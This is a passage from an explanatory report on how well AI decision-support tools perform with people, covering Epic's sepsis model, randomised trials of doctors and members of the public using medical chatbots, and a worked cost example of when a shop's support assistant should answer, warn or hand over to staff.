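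The new model also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues mostly found no drop when they cut off the scores at blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order.

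Calibration is still weak. Dutta and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.05 for the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time.

### Whether the alerts help patients

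A score can predict sepsis well without improving treatment. The most favourable result for Epic's model comes from Cull and colleagues. Their 746-bed hospital first ran the model without alerting staff, then began sending alerts at scores of 5 or more. Among patients who reached that score before getting suitable antibiotics, the death rate fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 20% to 61%).

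If the alerts caused even half of that reduction, they would be worth many interruptions. But a before-and-after study can't rule out that other changes at the hospital caused it. Dutta and colleagues also raise a problem with identifying sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are more alert to sepsis may record it in milder cases. Suppose 24 of 100 recorded patients die. If staff start recording another 50 patients who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls to 16% without saving anyone. Cull and colleagues themselves call for a more rigorous study.

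A randomised trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022, gives stronger evidence on treatment speed. Emergency patients whose sepsis alerts went to both the treating staff and a pharmacist got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. The pharmacist may have contributed as much to the difference as the score did. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which Epic's original model did not get antibiotics to patients sooner.

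To help, an alert must also arrive before staff would have acted without it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the formal onset of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the revised model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. By that standard, a typical correct alert would come too late to change the decision.

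But clinicians on a busy ward may be slower than people reading a case description. Wong and colleagues compared alerts with what staff did and found that the median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered a relevant test or antibiotics. The revised model could therefore help, but neither they nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether patients did better.

### Choosing a model, a threshold and when to interrupt

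A model's reported AUROC may be high partly because it includes many patients who are easy to classify. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Including them helped the revised model reach an AUROC of 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital buying a model needs the AUROC for the patients whose staff will get the alerts, calculated from scores produced before those staff have acted. It also needs the share of alerts that are correct.

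Each health system needs its own threshold, even with a good model. The table for the four health systems shows that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's. For the same 60% target, Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have been too high for Michigan and too low for the other three.

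The original model's results varied as widely. At a threshold of 5, it caught 86% of cases in South Carolina. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% at Michigan, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught only 14.7% in two county emergency departments. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of sepsis, so each hospital has reason to run the score silently and count cases by its own definition before switching on the alerts.

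The figures so far mostly count one alert per stay, and count it as correct if sepsis develops at any later point. They understate the false alerts seen by staff who get an alert at every high score. In the four health systems, finding one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours meant evaluating 24 to 69 alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by stay, and 24 when they counted individual predictions over an eight-hour horizon. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. The by-stay figure was higher partly because patients without sepsis usually left within hours and so had little time to reach a high score.

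Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. In a study by Tuttle and colleagues, eight-hour muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

Hospitals can also use the score without interrupting anyone. Wong and colleagues suggest adding high-scoring patients to a watchlist, where one in every four to eight would develop sepsis during their stay. A nurse could check these patients before anyone pages a doctor.

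## Medical chatbots in use: advice given too little or too much weight

Staff who ignore a sepsis alert are often right to do so, because most of the alerts are false. But doctors also ignore advice that is usually correct, and when they do, an accurate system helps their patients little. When people consult a chatbot at home, its advice is also limited by what they think to tell it.

### Doctors who gained almost nothing from GPT-4

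*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 US doctors in late 2023. All the doctors could use their usual references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

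For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group a doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

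Some of GPT-4's lead may reflect thoroughness rather than better diagnosis. The marking scheme gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a chatbot can do at length in seconds. Still, the doctors who had GPT-4 could have used its lists, and their scores mostly did not rise.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors, who had no training in writing prompts, got worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that doctors may have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. It points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

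To compare this trial with later ones, we can calculate how much of the available improvement the doctors got:

share of the gap closed = (score with AI − score without AI) / (score of AI alone − score without AI)

After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, and the doctors who had it closed about an eighth of that gap. This fraction resembles the weight of advice, but it uses scores instead of estimates.

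### Trials in which doctors gained more

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 13% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4 gives its view first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 66–83% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4 gives its view second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 45–57% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% | about 71% |
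| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | about 51% |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh's cases and marking scheme with 70 doctors. They showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw its analysis before answering. The other group answered first and pasted in their answers, and the chatbot replied with its own analysis and a summary of where the two disagreed. In that group, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. (The paper gives the AI's score alone as both 87% and 90%, hence the ranges in the table.)

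Nobody in this trial used an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether the difference came from the new procedure or from another year's familiarity with chatbots. The transcripts also suggested that the doctor's answers influenced the chatbot's "independent" analysis. If so, the chatbot's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence that the doctor is right.

In the trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the doctors had the training, and only access to the chatbot differed between the groups. The trial shows that trained doctors can benefit greatly from a chatbot. It is sometimes cited as evidence for training, but it doesn't show that the training caused the benefit. The doctors' low scores without the chatbot also left more room for improvement.

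The problem persisted with GPT-5, a newer model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, on difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. On 178 occasions, doctors who had answered wrongly saw a correct suggestion from the model. They corrected their answer on 85 of those occasions, slightly less than half.

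The task matters too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 US doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, although the trial began in the same month as Goh's. By contrast, in a trial covered by MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a medical chatbot cleared by European regulators made doctors faster but no more accurate.

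### Sound alerts that clinicians did not follow

These trials used written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. For about half of the 103 officers, a language model checked their notes during the visit and raised a red alert if it found a serious problem.

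Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

The alerts therefore deserved more weight than they got, although an officer may sometimes have known something about the patient that was not in the notes. Under Lange's total evidence view, that would be a legitimate reason not to defer to the alert.

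Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The officers' notes did improve. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, better decisions in a minority of visits would be hard to detect from the failure rate.

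Following a chatbot's advice more often is not always better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports on a study at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients after feedback from a language model and were highly satisfied with the feedback. However, they were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that agreed with an on-site doctor's decisions than ones that did not.

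### What members of the public lost in conversation

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to act out. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

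| | Model alone, given the whole scenario | Model in conversation | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 95% | about 69% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | Not reported | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and did worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a condition successfully were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

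The table shows two separate losses. The first occurred because people often gave the models less information than the scenario contained. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

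The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions, 39% of them relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. This looks more like an inability to tell good suggestions from bad ones than like general distrust. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

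The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so its results may not hold for newer models, which might ask better questions and rank their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a problem was. That study had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people do better with newer models. The trial with GPT-5 suggests that losses can persist with a stronger model, at least among doctors.

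Another objection is that the participants were acting. People with real symptoms know more about them than a script contains and have more reason to ask questions, but they may also be frightened or confused. The 95% figure also overstates how useful the models were, because an answer counted as correct if it named just one condition from the doctors' list. The choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models alone got it right only 56% of the time. There was therefore less accuracy to lose when people used them, and it fell by about 12 points, compared with about 60 for identifying conditions.

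### Inaccurate answers that people trusted

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) looked at the opposite risk. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from an online medical forum. Four doctors rated each answer, and the researchers classified 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants read a mix of these answers and doctors' replies from the forum.

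In the experiment that measured trust, nobody knew which answers came from a doctor:

| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the doctors' answers were short forum posts that readers found harder to understand. The more important result is that readers trusted the less accurate AI answers almost as much as the more accurate ones, which agrees with the UC Irvine finding that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

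An answer could be rated "low accuracy" without being false or dangerous, such as when one doctor marked it accurate and the other three marked it "maybe". Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and they said they would be fairly likely to look for more information. The study is good evidence that people trust low-accuracy answers, but weaker evidence of how often acting on those answers would harm them.

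Trained doctors also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial didn't test whether flawed advice was worse than none.

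Warning doctors about individual answers may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The average accuracy was the same for every case, so only the individual ratings could help them identify which answers to doubt. Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

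### What 83% accuracy means for a doctor

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

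This is strong evidence that a generalist working alone on such a case should give the system's diagnosis a lot of weight. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle these cases and that the study did not include them, so a hospital would need a different comparison.

An accuracy of 83% means about 52 wrong diagnoses in 304 cases. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the system's confidence was lower for those 52 than for the rest, or whether its confidence was calibrated. Systems A, B and C in the first section had the same accuracy but differed in both respects.

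The figure also does not show how well doctors would do with MAI-DxO, because the study compared the system alone with doctors who did not have it. If doctors started at 36% and closed an eighth of the gap between them and the system, as they did in Goh's trial, they would reach 42%. Closing half of it would bring them to about 60%, and closing four fifths to 74%. They could even beat the system's 83% if they knew the answer to some of the 52 cases and recognised when to overrule it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

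### Testing the person and the system together

A useful test has to record the person's answer without help, the advice, and the final answer. Suppose a doctor is right on 60 of 100 cases and an AI on 80, and their errors are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

A cautious doctor rejects the right advice in 16 of the 32 cases where she needs it, but never follows wrong advice when her own answer was right. She ends with 48 + 16 + 12 = 76 correct answers. A trusting doctor accepts the right advice in 28 of the 32 cases but gives up all 12 of her own right answers when the AI is wrong, so she also ends with 48 + 28 = 76. Both do worse than the AI alone. The cautious doctor needs better reasons to accept advice, while the trusting one needs better warnings. Because their final accuracy is the same, telling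 which remedy to try requires separate counts of right advice rejected and wrong advice followed.

Bentegeac and colleagues report that doctors failed to use correct advice from GPT-5 in 93 of 178 cases, while wrong advice led them to abandon only 1 of 69 correct answers. But the 69 seem to include nearly all the answers that were correct at first, even those GPT-5 agreed with. (Accuracy rose by 32 points through a net gain of 84 answers, which implies roughly 260 answers in total, and 25% of them, or about 65, were correct at first.) The rate should be calculated only from correct answers that were followed by a wrong suggestion. There must be fewer than 69 of these, so the true rate is higher than 1 in 69.

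A test also needs a separate group without AI. In the same trial, the doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions were right 25% of the time before seeing them, compared with 37% for the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Measuring their improvement from 25% would exaggerate the benefit of the suggestions.

People can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. Their assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could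 not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 points of the agreement, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62% to 75%. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors had no other references, with or without the suggestions.

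Tests of medical chatbots for the public have to include the conversation, because the advice depends on what users say. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on each scenario did not predict real people's scores. Exam questions were no substitute either, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

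The counts should also separate emergencies from minor complaints. Someone with a bleed around the brain may die if they follow advice to lie down in a dark room, while an unnecessary trip to hospital for a tension headache may take up only an evening.

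## A worked product decision: when a support assistant should answer, warn or hand over

A test of a person and a system together shows how good their joint decisions are. A company that runs an assistant also has to decide which questions the system should answer at all. The example in this section is invented. An online shop has a chatbot that drafts a reply to each customer's question and computes a score between 0 and 1 for the draft, which is its internal confidence. The shop's software can send the reply, send it with a warning, or pass the question to an employee. Staff have marked 1,000 past drafts as right or wrong, and the drafts fall into three bands:

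| Raw score | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 40 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 76% |

The scores are too high in every band, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.125. But answers in higher-scoring bands are correct more often, and the AUROC is 0.76.

A wrong answer costs the shop 20 euros on average, a handover costs 4, and a right answer costs nothing. A real company would have to estimate these figures. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, calculates the cost of a human review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. The shop's 4 euros covers eight minutes of an employee's time at 30 euros an hour. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, because it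 averages many small annoyances with a few expensive mistakes, like the refund advice that cost Air Canada $812.

### Chow's rule

If a draft has a chance p of being right, sending it costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, and handing the question over costs 4. Sending it is cheaper when

20 × (1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.8

In general, the system should answer only when

p > 1 − (cost of a handover / cost of a wrong answer)

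This is Chow's rule, which Chow published in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns. Compared with a handover, a right answer saves 4 and a wrong one loses 16, four times as much, so the rule is the same as the penalty rule for tests with k = 4.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises the expected cost, provided the confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that if the confidence is always too high or too low by the same amount, the cost rises with the size of that error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the shop only has to know which side of 80% each band is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for the same threshold, it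 makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Four policies compared

| Policy | Share answered | Answers that are wrong | Cost of errors | Cost of handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 24% | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| Hand over everything | 0% | None given | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Answer if the raw score is above 0.8 | 80% | 16% | 2,600 | 800 | 3,400 |
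| Answer if the band's measured accuracy is above 80% | 50% | 8% | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

An assistant that is 76% accurate costs the shop more than having no assistant if it answers everything. It saves the shop 1,200 if it answers only the top band, even though its drafts are no more accurate.

Using measured accuracy instead of raw scores saves 600, all of it in the middle band, where an answer costs 6 on average and a handover costs 4. Scores in the bottom band are 25 points too high, compared with 20 in the middle band, but this adds no cost because the raw score (0.70) and the measured accuracy (0.45) are both below the threshold. ECE counts both gaps, so it doesn't show which one costs the shop money.

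Most of the remaining cost comes from weak discrimination. If the scores separated right drafts from wrong ones perfectly, the shop would hand over only the 240 wrong ones, at a cost of 960. Recalibration can't achieve that, but better information sometimes helps. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes an assistant for sales staff who negotiate quotes with business customers. It also decides whether a manager should see a quote. Adding eight similar past cases to the prompt raised the AUROC of that decision from 0.631 to 0.782 on the cases that fixed rules had not settled.

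With handovers at 4, answering only the top band is the cheapest policy as long as a wrong answer costs between about 13 and 50, so the choice doesn't depend much on the estimate of 20. The finding that answering everything is worse than having no assistant is less certain, because it assumes that employees never make mistakes. If they got 4% of questions wrong, at the same 20 per error, a handover would cost 4.80 on average, and handing over everything would cost as much as answering everything.

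If staff have time for only 300 of the 1,000 questions, the shop should first hand over the whole bottom band, where each handover saves 7, and then 100 questions from the middle band, where each saves 2. The total would be 3,200.

### Sending the middle band with a warning

The shop's choice of action also determines how much authority a draft has. If the shop sends the draft as a plain reply under its own name, the customer may act on it at once. If the shop passes the question to an employee, the draft is only a suggestion that the employee can discard. A warning is meant to give the draft a level of authority between these two, but whether it does depends on how the customer responds to the warning.

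Suppose the shop sends the middle band with a note saying "This may be wrong, please check it against the linked policy page". A share h of customers check, which costs 1 each in time and annoyance, and they catch every error. The others act on the reply as it stands. The band then costs

300h + 1,800 × (1 − h) = 1,800 − 1,500h

Handing the band over costs 1,200, so the warning is better only if h is above 0.4. If 60% of customers check, the band costs 900 with the warning, and the total for all 1,000 questions falls to 2,500. If customers check as rarely as people open the links in Google's AI Overviews, the band costs more than 1,750, almost as much as with no warning.

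The 0.4 threshold also depends on what share of errors the checks catch. If they catch only 80%, h has to be above 0.53. If they catch half, the warning is no better than a handover even if every customer checks.

By the same arithmetic, a check is worthwhile whenever an answer is less than 95% likely to be right, so it is worthwhile in the top band too. The shop might therefore put the warning on both bands, but people may stop responding to a warning they see on every reply. If the wider warning reduced the share who check by more than a sixth, the shop would lose more in the middle band than it gained in the top one.

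To estimate h, the shop could randomly assign middle-band questions to a warning or a handover and compare the full costs. With 300 customers in the warning group and a true share near 40%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. Staff would have to follow up the wrong answers and count how many customers acted on them. Counting clicks on the policy page isn't enough, because a customer can open the page and still miss the error.

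### Temperature scaling

The shop replaced each raw score with the accuracy that staff measured in that band. A more common correction is temperature scaling. A model that chooses between options computes a number zᵢ for each option i, and its probability for that option becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were, and a higher T moves them closer together, which lowers the model's confidence. A developer takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong and picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on them, without changing the model itself.

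For a single score that an answer is right, the formula reduces to

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1 / T) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the raw score and p′ the corrected one. To turn 0.95 into 0.92, T has to be about 1.2. To turn 0.90 into 0.70, it has to be about 2.6. No positive T can turn 0.70 into 0.45, because the formula never moves a score across 50%.

A single temperature for all three bands is a compromise. On the shop's 1,000 answers, log loss is lowest at a T of about 1.64, which gives corrected scores of 86%, 79% and 63%. These scores happen to lead to the right decisions, but only just. If a handover cost 4.40 instead of 4, the threshold would be 78% and the system would answer the middle band at an average cost of 6 per question, more than a handover would cost. If a wrong answer cost 40, the threshold would be 90% and the system would hand over the top band, although answering it would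 be cheaper.

Liu and Du fitted a separate temperature for each of their assistant's two decisions. ECE fell from 0.032 to 0.016 for whether to involve a manager, but rose slightly, from 0.016 to 0.018, for whether to commit to a quote. A correction is therefore worth testing before use, and some scores don't need one.

### Labels from the product's own traffic

All these methods need marked answers, which should be to questions the product really receives. Sampling by band makes good use of the markers' time. With 100 marked answers from the middle band, an observed accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is just small enough to conclude that the band's accuracy is below 80%. With 30 answers the margin is about 16 points, and the shop couldn't be sure of that. The bottom band is so far below the threshold that 30 answers would be enough.

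Marking errors can also change the decision. If markers wrongly failed one right answer in eight, a band that was really right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 70% of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found right answers marked wrong in a standard trivia test. An automatic comparison with the answer key gave two models accuracies of 86% and 88%. After the researchers read every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, the accuracies rose to 91% and 92%. They did not reread the answers marked right, so they could have missed some that were wrong. A shop should have someone recheck a sample of the answers marked right and a sample of those marked wrong.

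The shop can also use the marked answers to see how the error rate changes with the share of questions answered, which researchers plot as a risk-coverage curve. Its error rate is 8% when the assistant answers 50% of questions, 16% when it answers 80%, and 24% when it answers all of them. Some developers choose a point on this curve by setting a target. Liu and Du used the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions in their validation data were wrong. On 1,512 test decisions in simulated negotiations, their assistant settled 38.0% by itself and left 19.5% to the salesperson. Fixed pricing rules sent the other 42.5% to a manager, whatever the model's confidence. In the cases the assistant settled, its commitment decisions were right 89.4% of the time, close to the 90% target.

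However, a limit on the average error rate can allow answers that lose money. If the shop set that limit at 17%, it would answer questions in both upper bands, because their combined error rate is 16%. The top band's lower error rate would bring the average under the limit, even though answers in the middle band lose money.

A band can also mix different types of question. The top band might consist of 400 delivery questions, of which the assistant gets 97% right, and 100 refund questions, of which it gets 72% right, for an overall accuracy of 92%. Handing over the refund questions would cost 400, while answering them would cost 560. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a more extreme case in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and spotting toxic comments. Its behaviour implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual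 groups of cases, the implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The shop would have to repeat these checks whenever the model changes, but it may not know when that happens. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that a supplier may change a hosted model without giving it a new version name. Marking a small random sample of answers every week would catch a large change even if the supplier did not announce it. The paper also describes its thresholds as practical settings rather than literal probabilities, and leaves open whether a threshold chosen for one subject works for another.

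### Letting the model judge itself

If the supplier doesn't provide token probabilities, the shop can ask the model how sure it is. Meyer and colleagues got good results from this on 99 trivia questions. The confidence DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, and ECEs below 0.05. Asking each question three more times and counting the matching answers worked less well (AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790). In 4 of DeepSeek's 9 errors and 2 of Sonnet's 8, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and trivia questions are easier to judge than questions about a shop's refund policy.

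The wording of the confidence request also matters. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, for example as the chance of being wrong instead of right. Rewording the request moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, which the shop also uses. Rephrasing the prompt could therefore change how the shop's assistant handles 40 to 90 of every 1,000 questions, so the shop has to test the prompt and the threshold together.

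A shop could go further and let the model decide when to hand over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this by telling eight models how accurate a prediction rule was for a given case, then asking each model whether to act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. Some models mostly acted even when the stated accuracy was below 60%, while others handed over most cases at 90%. Larger models were not consistently closer to a sensible threshold.

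When the researchers told the models that an error cost four times as much as a handover, which makes 75% the right threshold, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%. Adding more reasoning raised that to 87%. The researchers also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that worked through the cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes. But when they stopped supplying the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The training taught it to apply the rule, which ordinary software can do in one line, but the shop would still need to measure the 92%, 70% and 45%.

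The shop could also use a model trained to abstain, like the one by Arora and colleagues in the section on post-training. If c is the reward for falling back, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above c, so the shop's costs correspond to c = 0.8. Their modified training objective maximises

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong)

This does not reproduce Chow's rule exactly. If a model has a fixed chance q of being right on each question it tries, it maximises the quantity by always trying when q is at least c, and by trying a share (1 − c) / (1 − q) of the time otherwise. With c = 0.8, an ideal model would still answer two thirds of the shop's middle band and about a third of the bottom one, for a total cost of about 3,700, which is more than trusting the raw scores would cost. The model that Arora and colleagues trained was more cautious on competition maths, where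 it answered 8.9% of problems wrongly, while the formula would allow up to 20%.

On maths problems, however, their models got more right answers for a given error rate than models trained to state a calibrated confidence, with a threshold then applied to it. Some of the caution also carried over to unanswerable questions on subjects such as history and medicine. They have not tested the method on coding agents or long tasks. A shop that used such a model would lose the scores that let it treat the middle band differently from the bottom one.

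### The Workado case: a true figure for the wrong text

A seller may have measured a tool's accuracy on material quite different from the buyer's. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, brought a case of this kind against Workado. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate.

According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's product used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. When the students tested the model on a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text, its best accuracy was 74.5%.

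The FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025 and said in its press release that the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content was just 53%. That number is actually the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model caught. If it and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human ones. The tool would then have missed nearly half of the AI text but seldom accused a human writer. Neither number supports the advertised 98%, but a teacher worried about false accusations and an editor trying to catch AI articles would interpret them very differently.

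The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC says the company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance for four years. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require the company to publish any figure.

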